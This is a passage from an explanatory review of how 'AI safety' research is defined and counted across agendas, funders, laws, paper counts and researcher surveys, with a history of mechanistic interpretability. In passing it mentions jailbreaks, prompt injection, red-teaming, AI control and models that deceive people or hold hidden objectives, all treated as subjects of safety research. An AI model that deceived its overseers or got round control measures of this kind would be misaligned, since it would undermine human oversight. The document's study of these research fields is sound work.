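| Tampering with a model's weights | Under robustness | Under the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter |
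| Mechanistic interpretability | A unique way to assess a model's internal processing | Unclear whether it has unique practical value |
| Explainability | A paragraph: useful for diagnosing errors and assigning responsibility, but often unreliable | No paragraph in the corresponding section |
| A model's written reasoning | Under interpretability | Under monitoring and control |

The 2026 edition had more evidence on robustness. It cites a competition in which people found over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems in public use, but also reports that developers have made their safeguards much harder to get round. These findings are compatible because the number of successful attacks doesn't measure how hard each one was. The edition suggests larger-scale adversarial training and changes to the training algorithms. It also calls for defences against prompt injection, which has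 become more pressing now that AI agents can act on a user's behalf.

Expectations of interpretability fell, though less abruptly than the table suggests. The 2025 edition already called for techniques that beat black-box methods. By 2026 some developers were using interpretability to supplement their alignment tests and to monitor deployed models. The contributors still doubted that new techniques were broadly competitive with simple ones, and they made determining whether they were the main goal for safety-focused work. They also renamed the section "Understanding system behavior and cognition" and added research that uses behavioural experiments to study models, much as psychologists study people.

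The missing paragraph on explainability may not mean much, since it was short and the whole section was reorganised. A companion report on managing the risks of AI agents also includes legibility among its ten principles. However, the 2025 paragraph was where the agenda mentioned accountability for system failures as a use of explanation. The section that replaced it is about checking whether a system is safe, and has less to offer someone who wants to challenge a decision.

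The 2026 edition also warns about safetywashing, which it describes as using safety to motivate work that has no net value for safety. The contributors apply this warning to methods for overseeing systems too capable for people to oversee reliably, because developers could use the same methods to build more capable systems. They do not extend it to robustness or interpretability, although the reasoning could apply to any technique that makes a model more useful.

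These agendas record what a large group of experts wants, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judgements would be, because some of the same people helped write them. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and sat on the committees for both editions of the *Consensus*, which draws many of its proposals from that report. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann coordinated the writing of both editions and also worked on or advised the report. Hendrycks contributed to both editions.

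### Funders

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, offered $20 million over two years in a programme run with two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), is unusually explicit about the boundary. Its list of exclusions ends with "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope", which on its face applies the source-of-harm criterion.

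NSF also used a version of the differential criterion. It excluded projects that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary measures, such as accuracy. It made interpretability conditionally eligible, saying that safety may "in some instances" require new methods for inspecting and interpreting a model's internal logic, to find unexpected behaviour that black-box testing would miss. A search for a hidden objective fits that description well. NSF listed finance among the fields of application, but explaining a refused loan fits the description only if the explanation exposes a fault in the model.

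NSF excluded work on protecting systems from real attackers, but it still funded the use of much the same methods to prevent accidents. One of the projects in the $10.9 million of awards it announced under the programme was to stress-test self-driving software with adversarial scenarios. Researchers who do this take the attacker's role to find situations in which the car would crash.

NSF had not stopped funding security research. In 2018, its cybersecurity programme committed $10 million over five years to a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, according to EnterpriseTech's *NSF Funds Cybersecurity, Trusted AI Research* (2018). The exclusion in the safety call may have been meant only to keep two programmes from funding the same work. If so, it reflects how NSF divides its budget more than what its staff think safety is. A separate award for early-career research covers both safety and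 security. CPS-VO's *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a project to protect "users from systems and systems from attack".

The programme did not settle the definition of safety for its own researchers either. In February 2025 its grant-holders met other safety researchers at a University of Pennsylvania workshop. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the workshop's report, calls on designers of learning algorithms, who have traditionally aimed for accuracy, to make safety a primary goal. One of its key questions is what definition of safety suits a given application. Open Philanthropy, the programme's philanthropic partner, had meanwhile published its own call for technical safety research, with adversarial machine learning as one group of topics and model transparency as another. The programme had excluded adversaries two years earlier.

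DARPA, the US military's research agency, had treated adversarial attacks as a safety problem from the start. When it announced its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), DARPA (2019) described an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit, and called such attacks an "acute safety challenge". DARPA (2021) used the phrase "safety challenge" again when it released GARD's datasets and testing tools to the public. NSF would soon exclude this kind of research from its safety programme, though the two agencies didn't disagree about any fact. A car that drives through a stop sign endangers people whether a vandal or snow has hidden the lettering. DARPA was describing that danger, while NSF was sorting projects by its cause.

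Even the meaning of "deception" depends on the funder. In GARD's title, it refers to an attacker deceiving a model. The 2026 *Consensus* uses the word for a model deceiving people, and expresses the hope that interpretability will help detect this.

DARPA also paid for research on explanation through its Explainable AI (XAI) programme, announced in 2016. The programme aimed to make models easier to explain without making them much less accurate, and to help users understand the systems they work with, trust them to the right degree and manage them effectively. An analyst deciding whether to act on a model's recommendation needs this kind of help. Such work prevents harm when it stops people from trusting a faulty model, but much of its value comes from making good models usable.

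A newer DARPA programme uses the language of security. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the programme will assemble a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. Its targets include a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider attacks on several sensors. It will receive different amounts of information about the systems so that DARPA can see how much an attacker's access matters.

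These tests are much more realistic than small changes to a photograph, and Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for research on systems with several sensors. But applying the aim criterion gives no clear result, because a military vehicle that is harder to fool may protect its own side and avoid some mistakes, but may also be more effective at harming the people it is used against.

### Standards, laws and the names of institutes

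NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST mentions adversarial examples under security and gives explanation its own heading. The framework therefore places both subjects alongside safety, as parts of trustworthiness.

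NIST also uses some terms differently from the researchers. In the framework, explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns what its output means in context. Mechanistic interpretability would therefore be closer to what NIST calls explainability, so anyone who compares such documents only by their headings is likely to misclassify it.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these characteristics legal requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to hire people or judge creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. For a bank, clear instructions and information about the system's limits might do much to meet this requirement. The article does not require anyone to explain the model's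 internal computations. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires protection against both accidents and attacks but classifies them separately, with errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness and adversarial examples under cybersecurity. For the most capable general-purpose models, however, Article 55 requires developers to carry out adversarial testing as part of identifying and reducing systemic risks, and it has a separate requirement for cybersecurity.

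The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Articles 13 and 15 were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Such a delay changes what companies must do and when, but it does not affect whether robustness or explanation makes a system safer.

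Governments have also renamed whole institutions. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Japan and South Korea kept the older name, and their AI Safety Institutes are listed with the British AI Security Institute among the contributors to the 2026 edition of the *Consensus*.

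The British announcement signalled a change in priorities as well as name. But a researcher who tested models for jailbreaks at the institute could have run the same prompts on the same model before and after the change. The institute's staff also later helped run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Bengio and colleagues record in their list of contributors.

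## Counts of published papers

Counts of papers show what researchers have published, rather than what institutions want from safety research, which appears in agendas, funding calls and laws. Several groups have used such counts to measure the size of the field and where robustness and explainability fit within it. Their rules for which papers to include differ so much that the totals mean little unless the reader knows the rules.

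### Three conferences from 2019 to 2026

The most recent figures come from a 2026 count of all papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort 55,794 papers into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The compilers defined AI safety as work on misalignment and on frontier systems, the most capable ones. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in that class.

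| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers classed as safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The growth of the conferences over this period explains little of the increase. If safety had kept its 2019 share of papers, the 2026 conferences would have had about 40 safety papers instead of 999.

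The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects. Interpretability was the largest, with 657 papers (28%), followed by alignment training with 457, adversarial robustness with 298 (13%) and red-teaming with 286. Interpretability and adversarial robustness together account for 41% of the safety papers. Adding red-teaming, which often consists of trying jailbreaks, brings the share to more than half. By these counts, interpretability and adversarial robustness look like the core of the field.

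But these papers are only part of the research on either subject. The safety class includes interpretability but excludes explainable AI by definition. The scheme also seems to split robustness, since it counts adversarial robustness as safety but puts reliability in another class. The compilers concede that the boundary is fuzzy and publish the model's reasoning for each safety paper so that others can check it.

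Silva and Oduro used similar classes for their own count. They divided robustness research between language models and narrow vision models, and they also divided research on explanation. Interpreting "highly capable systems" counts as safety, while explanation "for narrow or deployed models" belongs to a separate class, reliability and explainable AI. Two papers could therefore use the same algorithm and fall into different classes. Silva and Oduro describe the definitions as their main design decision, because the language models they used for the count did not learn from the data what counts as safety.

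Silva and Oduro applied these definitions to 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and found 2,182 safety papers. The share of safety papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, close to the 0.7% and 6.1% in the three-conference count. This agreement suggests that the sorting was reliable, but it is weak evidence about where the boundary should be, because both groups drew it in nearly the same place. Silva and Oduro also found that only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Some of the other safety papers may have mentioned different dangers, such as loss of control. Still, a paper could be classified as safety research because of the system it studied, whether or not it mentioned harm to people.

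The model probably put most research on adversarial examples outside the safety class. Nicholas Carlini, who led the work on evaluating robustness, kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. The 298 adversarial-robustness papers in the safety class would be about 2% of that, though the comparison is rough because Carlini's list covers far more than three conferences. The early years of the conference count also support this conclusion. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022, yet the model classified only 105 of the 13,341 papers from those years as safety papers on any subject.

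Some of the 25-fold rise in safety's share in the table must come from researchers who changed their target when the whole field did. A researcher might have attacked image classifiers in 2019 and moved on to jailbreaks in 2025, with the same interests and much the same methods. The 2019 papers would probably count as reliability and the 2025 papers as safety. The count does not distinguish such researchers from people who took up a new problem because they were worried about it.

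### Who writes the safety papers

The conference count also covers safety papers' links to safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Its compilers drew up a list of these, searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for the names, and had a language model check the matches. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a name on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, excluding 45 papers whose text the compilers could not retrieve. The number of linked papers rose thirtyfold, but their share fell from 56% to 16% because the number of papers without a link rose from 4 to 804.

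Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a link, but nine papers are too few to support a percentage. With two fewer links, the share would have been a third. It is safer to compare 2026 with the previous seven years combined. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers from all years had a link. Excluding 2026, the figures are about 450 of 1,350, or a third, so the linked share in 2026 was about half that of the previous seven years. The compilers think they missed around 10% of the links to organisations, which is not enough to change this result.

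Mainstream machine learning appears to have absorbed safety research in terms of authorship, since most papers in the safety class now come from people with no visible tie to a safety organisation. However, the count leaves out workshop papers, preprints that no conference accepted, and blog posts, where safety organisations publish much of their work. For example, it includes only nine papers on AI control, which is about limiting what a possibly misaligned model can do. Safety organisations therefore probably produce a larger share of all safety research than of the safety papers at these conferences.

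A link to an organisation on the list is also a poor guide to a researcher's motive. The list includes Google DeepMind, which appears on 107 of the papers, and OpenAI, which appears on 74, and both companies employ many people who have commercial reasons for their research. A professor paid only by a university may work on jailbreaks out of fear of a catastrophe and have no link to the list. The acknowledgements also depend heavily on one funder, since Open Philanthropy appears in 120 papers and the next most frequent philanthropic funder appears in ten.

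Even if outsiders do write most of the papers, this may be because mainstream researchers took up the safety community's problems, in which case the community changed what other people work on. Or mainstream researchers may have kept studying the most widely used models, which by 2024 were language models, and so produced work that counts as safety research without intending to. The safety community would then have made little difference. Citations could help to decide between these explanations. The first is better supported if the outsiders' papers build on earlier work from safety organisations, and the second if they mostly cite one another and the older literature on adversarial examples. The compilers suggest a study of citations as future work.

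### Two earlier counts

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, divided the field into subfields, such as explainability, robustness, fairness and value alignment, and wrote a search query for each. They adjusted the queries until about 90% of sampled results were on topic, then counted the papers they found from 1985 to 2019. Interpretability and explainable AI contributed more to the growth of "AI safety" than any other subfield, and adversarial robustness was also growing strongly.

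This collection would surprise most self-described safety researchers. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of its technical papers than any other journal. Decision trees appeared as a keyword 1,017 times and fuzzy systems, which reason with degrees of truth, 929 times. Juric and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to near-term applications in areas such as medicine and transport. Their 90% figure only means that a search for explainability found papers about explainability. Because they had defined explainability as part of AI safety before searching, they counted its growth as growth in AI safety.

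CSET's study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), is more interesting because it starts from a map of the scientific literature that groups papers by their citations, which doesn't depend on anyone's definition of safety. Toner and Acharya looked for clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained a keyword such as "adversarial example" or "explainab*" (the asterisk stands for any ending). They found 42 clusters and, after reading titles and then samples of abstracts, kept eight. These contained 15,197 papers, under 1% of the 1.9 million papers in AI clusters.

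Three of the eight clusters were about robustness and together had 6,154 papers. The largest, with 4,406, was almost entirely about adversarial examples. The two most-cited papers in the robustness clusters were early papers by Szegedy and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues. Two clusters on interpretability had 5,004 papers in total. The remaining three were about reward learning, in which a system works out its goal from human behaviour or feedback.

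Toner and Acharya estimated that 96% of the papers in the large adversarial cluster were relevant to robustness, but they did not consider why researchers had written them. They did consider motives for other subjects. They found reward learning an awkward fit for AI safety partly because much of the work seemed to have other purposes, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They also left out a cluster on "disentanglement", which makes a model's internal representations easier to interpret, and noted that researchers often pursue it for other reasons. If they had applied the same test to adversarial examples, they might have had to leave out a good part of their largest cluster.

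"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was not in any of the map's eight clusters. Toner and Acharya found it in a separate cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI, along with books on superintelligence and the singularity. So at least up to 2021, people who wrote about AI safety as such and people who wrote about adversarial examples were mostly citing different literatures. Separate clusters can still have many citations between them, so this does not show that the two groups ignored each other. But the clusters are better evidence than any of the totals about whether they formed one community, because the clusters reflect who cited whom.

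The map suggests a motive other than safety for interpretability research. The European Union came a close second to the United States in this area, but not in robustness research. Toner and Acharya think one reason may be the EU's 2016 privacy law, which led to a long debate about whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

### Companies and generative AI

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) used a much narrower rule. It counted papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that appeared on the website of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or had a first author from one of them. The papers also had to be relevant to developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from accidents or misuse. Of the 80 papers that qualified, 19 (24%) were on mechanistic interpretability and 10 (13%) on robustness. The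 largest group, with 31 papers, was on better ways of using human feedback in training.

These shares are close to the 28% and 13% in the conference count, partly by chance. Delaney and colleagues counted only mechanistic interpretability, while the conference count groups all kinds of interpretability under one subject. The conference count also has separate subjects for red-teaming and safeguards, and Delaney and colleagues might have classed some of those papers as robustness. With only 80 papers, moving three to another category changes a share by almost four percentage points.

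Publication habits probably distort the comparison too. As Delaney and colleagues point out, companies can publish mechanistic interpretability research without much worry, but some research on adversarial robustness is safer to keep secret because it could help attackers get round defences. The published papers may therefore understate how much robustness work the companies do. This is one reason Delaney and colleagues also analysed the companies' incentives.

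*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Social Science Research Council, covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. A language model classed 1,178 of them, or 12%, as work on "safety and reliability", which includes any attempt to make models safer or more reliable. This share is three times that in the conference count, but the difference doesn't measure how much more these institutions care about safety, because the two counts started from different collections of papers and the conference count put reliability in a separate class.

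The eight categories used by Strauss and colleagues include interpretability and transparency but not robustness. A paper on jailbreaks would have to go under privacy and security, or perhaps testing and evaluation. Their results therefore give no separate count for robustness, although papers on it may well be included under other categories.

These counts are not all independent. Strauss and colleagues took part of their data from Delaney and colleagues, who had consulted Toner and Acharya's study when choosing their categories. Toner and Acharya, like Juric and colleagues, started from DeepMind's 2018 scheme of specification, robustness and assurance, which already included adversarial robustness and explainability. Later findings that both subjects are large parts of AI safety therefore partly reflect the influence of that scheme.

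### A search for "robust*"

The review that relies most openly on search terms is also the one with the most ambitious conclusion. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched the titles, abstracts and keywords in two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, in November 2023. In outline, their query was

$$\text{(AI terms)} \wedge (\text{safe*} \vee \text{robust*} \vee \text{align*}) \wedge \text{(life-cycle terms)}$$

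where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", and the life-cycle terms are words such as "design", "train" and "deploy". The search found 2,666 papers. Another 117 came from following references to and from 11 influential papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then excluded any paper that was not mainly about AI, that was too specific to one application, or whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. They kept 383.

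The query is more likely to find papers on adversarial robustness than papers on explainability. Nearly every paper on defending against adversarial examples contains the search term "robust", but the query has no term for explanation or interpretability. A paper on saliency maps would turn up only if it also contained a word like "safe" or "robust", or if one of the 11 starting papers led to it. Even so, a lack of monitoring, which includes the black-box problem, was the second most common of the eight types of risk in the review, behind noise and outliers and ahead of adversarial attacks, which were sixth.

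### One paper, eight answers

A hypothetical paper shows how much these rules matter. Suppose a university group finds a more efficient way to do adversarial training on a convolutional network, a standard design for image classifiers. The abstract reports better robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and does not mention safety. The table does not account for differences in the years the datasets cover, and it includes the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research with a classifier trained on judgements by CSET staff. ETO's broad definition covers work to ensure that AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world conditions, "with minimal adverse side effects".

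| Dataset | Would the paper count as safety research? |
|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Yes, if its wording matches their query for robustness |
| Toner and Acharya | Yes: its references would place it among papers on adversarial examples |
| ETO | Probably: adversarial examples are on the list of included topics, but an emphasis on benchmark scores counts against a paper |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | No: the search would find it, but it states no safety motive |
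| Silva and Oduro | No: robustness of a narrow model belongs to reliability |
| Three-conference count | Probably not: an image classifier is not a frontier system |
| Delaney and colleagues | No: the first author does not work for one of the three companies |
| Strauss and colleagues | No: the paper is not about generative AI |

Small changes to the paper would alter these answers, even if the training method stayed the same. If the group added a sentence about the danger of self-driving cars misreading signs, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would probably include the paper. If the group used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, instead of a convolutional network, the paper might pass the first filter of Strauss and colleagues, because "transformer" is one of their search terms, provided the group was at one of their six universities. If the group tested the method on a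 frontier chatbot, Silva and Oduro would probably move the paper from reliability to safety.

This happens to real papers too. A bibliography of research on the safety of transformative AI (systems powerful enough to change society profoundly) used a version of the counterfactual criterion, leaving out papers that people would probably have written without any concern about such systems. Its compilers mentioned adversarial examples as a topic that would otherwise have swamped it. But they found papers by asking safety organisations and following references in review articles, and they tried to be complete only for the organisations' own research. This is probably why they included one of Hendrycks's papers on making image classifiers robust, which had co-authors at DeepMind, but missed his benchmark of robustness to corrupted images, which had no DeepMind co-authors but about four times as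 many citations. When a critic pointed this out, they added the benchmark but expected to remove it later as too near-term. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, by contrast, list it among the most influential papers in their review.

ETO sensibly tells readers to treat its figures as estimates, since nobody has an objective definition of AI safety research. But "estimate" may suggest that better methods would bring the figures closer to a true number. Better methods will not settle the disagreement if it is about what to count.

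### The case for a plural field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue in their review against the idea that AI safety is essentially about existential risk. They think this idea may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, lead the public to believe that safety is only about extreme scenarios, and turn people who doubt those scenarios against safety measures in general. They propose treating AI safety as a continuation of the safety work that engineers have long done on aircraft, medicines and computer networks. This would leave room for many motives, including concern about existential risk, which they say they do not want to diminish.

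Their evidence is the range of problems in the 383 papers. They mapped which terms occurred together in the abstracts, found four groups, and compare each with an older discipline. Work on trust and accountability resembles the protection of passengers and patients. Safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error within set limits, resembles control engineering. Robustness to noisy data resembles reliability engineering, and adversarial attack and defence resembles cybersecurity.

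Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review cannot show how much of AI safety concerns everyday reliability, because the share depends on the search terms, which included robustness. Someone who searched for "catastroph*" and "existential" would find a much narrower field and could claim just as much support for the opposite view. The share also depends on the decision to leave out forums such as LessWrong, where people often discuss existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list this omission among their limitations.

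But part of their case still holds. To refute the claim that safety research is always about existential risk, they need only enough clear counterexamples, however they found them. The review included robustness papers only if they gave safety as a reason for the work, so using the word "robust" was not enough. Authors can easily claim such a motive, which is a problem with the aim criterion in general, but it is unlikely that hundreds of them were all insincere.

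The comparison with older disciplines is weaker. Engineers in almost every field care about reliability, so a resemblance is easy to find and doesn't show that the research descends from safety engineering or uses its methods. The three harms are claims about how researchers and the public react to a description of the field. They might well be true, but testing them would require surveys or experiments rather than a review of papers. Whether the field *should* be plural also can't be settled by counting papers.

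Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh relied less on search terms in their 2026 follow-up, which proposed critical bridging. Using the same exclusion rules, they added 1,397 papers from 35 safety labs and other organisations and from individual researchers, bringing the safety collection to 1,780. For comparison, they took the complete proceedings of two AI ethics conferences, a total of 1,770 papers. Words related to adversarial attacks and robustness were characteristic of the safety papers, partly because about a fifth of those papers came from the earlier review's search.

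The result on explanation is more trustworthy because neither collection was built by searching for that topic. Lack of interpretability was a prominent concern in both. The ethics papers dealt more with explanations that were missing, unsuitable or impossible to act on, while the safety papers concentrated on using mechanistic interpretability to understand, monitor and control models. Some papers didn't fit this pattern, including mathematical work on mechanistic interpretability in the ethics collection. One of the two researchers labelled all the papers from their titles and abstracts alone, so the finer distinctions are uncertain, but the broad difference matches the one between the refused loan applicant and the team searching for a hidden objective.

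## Surveys and histories of how researchers use the safety label

Counting papers reveals little about why people wrote them or whether they would call their own work safety research. Surveys reveal more, but most that ask AI researchers about "AI safety" explain the term first, which makes it hard to learn what the respondents would have meant by it.

### Surveys that supplied a definition

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. They wrote to 3,030 people in autumn 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. Before asking about safety, they described safety research as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Their examples were making algorithms interpretable to humans, making systems robust to distributional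 shifts or adversarial inputs, and making a system's behaviour match its operator's true intentions. Among respondents, 68% wanted this research to have a higher priority.

Most respondents therefore supported safety research under a definition that included both subjects. Because Zhang and colleagues supplied that definition, we don't know whether respondents would have counted either subject as safety research themselves. The definition also doesn't mention harm, so a researcher could favour more safety research only because they wanted AI to work better.

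A question about experience has the same problem. On a scale from 0 to 4, 15% of respondents chose 4, "very familiar", for which the questionnaire gave having worked on the topic as an example. Respondents had just read that work on adversarial examples counts as safety, so someone who had spent years on it without ever calling it safety could honestly choose 4. The 15% is therefore a poor estimate of how many respondents saw themselves as safety researchers.

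The research organisation AI Impacts uses a stricter definition in its surveys. Safety research must aim primarily to minimise the risks of AI rather than improve capabilities, and risk reduction that more capable systems would bring anyway does not count. This combines the aim criterion with something close to the differential criterion. The examples include interpretability, but only if its purpose is to make systems safer and more robust. The other examples in the original version are research on long-term existential risks, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system has some property) and policy research; adversarial robustness is not listed. The university group that trains a more robust image classifier would easily fit Zhang and colleagues' definition, but would fit this one only if its main aim was to reduce risk.

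In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted more priority for safety research under the AI Impacts definition. Zhang and colleagues rewrote that definition after consulting safety researchers, and they warn that the new wording may explain some of the difference between 47% and the 68% they found in 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% of 1,329 respondents wanted more priority in October 2023, with almost the same definition as in 2016. So support did rise, although it is unclear how much of the rise had happened by 2019.

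Grace and colleagues also tested the definition by randomly giving some respondents an additional example of safety research, work on measuring and reducing bias in AI models. It made no significant difference to the answers (p = 0.56). This may be only weak evidence that few researchers have strong feelings about whether work on bias belongs in AI safety. Respondents had four other examples and may not have paid much attention to the fifth. The question was also about how much priority safety should have, and someone can support a field while disagreeing with part of its definition.

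Respondents supported safety research in general more than work on alignment, its most characteristic problem. Over half called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today. A person can consistently want more safety research than there is now and still rank alignment as equal to other subjects.

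These 2023 figures appear to be the latest that AI Impacts has published on the question. It ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. People who share that policy view can still disagree about whether robustness is safety research.

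The FAQ also uses the label differently from the questionnaire. When AI Impacts discusses there whether safety researchers were more likely to answer the survey, it defines their community as people whose professional focus is reducing existential risk from AI. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and AI Impacts treats this figure as a rough upper limit on the community's share of respondents. If so, most of the 70% who wanted more safety research were outside the safety community under this narrow definition.

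None of these surveys asked researchers to decide for themselves what counts as AI safety. A better survey would describe some projects, such as the loan explanations and the search for a hidden objective, and ask respondents which ones count, without giving them a definition. The answers would show what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the operative concept of AI safety.

### Where experts rank the two subjects

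O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers about priorities within the field. They ran the survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, from December 2024 to March 2025. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one of 105 areas of technical research. Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated the areas in them from 1 to 5 on two statements: that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

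O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement. The numbers of raters are in brackets.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Explainability | 40 | 4.00 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 13.71 |
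| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 51 | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 12.19 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 65 | 3.25 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 9.75 |

With so few raters, the exact ranks mean very little. If one of the four people who rated jailbreak defence had given it one more point on each statement, it would have risen from 51st to about 37th. Comparisons within a category are somewhat more reliable. All five areas in the robustness category had four raters, probably the same four people. They scored methods for controlling models that may be untrustworthy, which came 15th, much higher than defences against small changes to an input. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written notable papers in each area, so respondents would, if anything, be expected to favour their own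 subjects.

Interpretability researchers agreed that their methods should be validated, and the ratings for this work were among the most consistent in the survey. Feature and circuit analysis, which looks for meaningful units inside a model and the connections between them, had the second-highest disagreement. Its average rating was middling because some people thought it was very important and others didn't.

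A low rank also doesn't mean that an area is outside the field. O'Brien and colleagues had put every area on the list before anyone rated it, and an area that already has plenty of funding might score badly on what another $10 million would achieve. Robustness in vision systems, where research on adversarial examples began, has no rank because too few people rated it. No area of fairness, accountability or privacy has a rank either.

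The study's own label changed too, though the 53 experts and 105 areas stayed the same. Its welcome page described the survey as being about "AI Assurance and Reliability". The published report is about "AI Reliability & Security", while the ICML version of *Expert Survey* has "AI Safety & Security" in its title.

### How "mechanistic" came to describe a community

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". One technical meaning is explaining a model by its causal mechanisms, and the other is any study of a model's internals. A third meaning is based on community, and the fourth covers all interpretability research. Their history explains how a term for a method acquired the other meanings.

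By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing studies of what neural networks had learned about language. They trained probes to find grammatical information in a network's activations and looked for individual neurons that responded to sentiment or syntax. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, added an interpretability track in 2020.

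Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, groups of connected components that together perform a task, from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to distrust. The approach was new in computer vision. Olah and several colleagues then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, but NLP researchers had already been studying the internals of those models for years.

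The people who followed them often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many were convinced that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models better could reduce it. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because the findings might help people build more capable models. Many NLP researchers didn't know about this work, and the newcomers may have assumed that those researchers stayed off the forums because they weren't interested.

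The division had little to do with method, as the treatment of activation patching shows. In this technique, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. In a popular 2022 guide, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the paper on ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model. He classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic, although it uses activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique's first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, before the newcomers had turned to language models.

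When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers criticized them for rediscovering old results. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others as important, but objected that it ignored about five years of work on the same topics. Jacob Andreas, another language researcher, wrote that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

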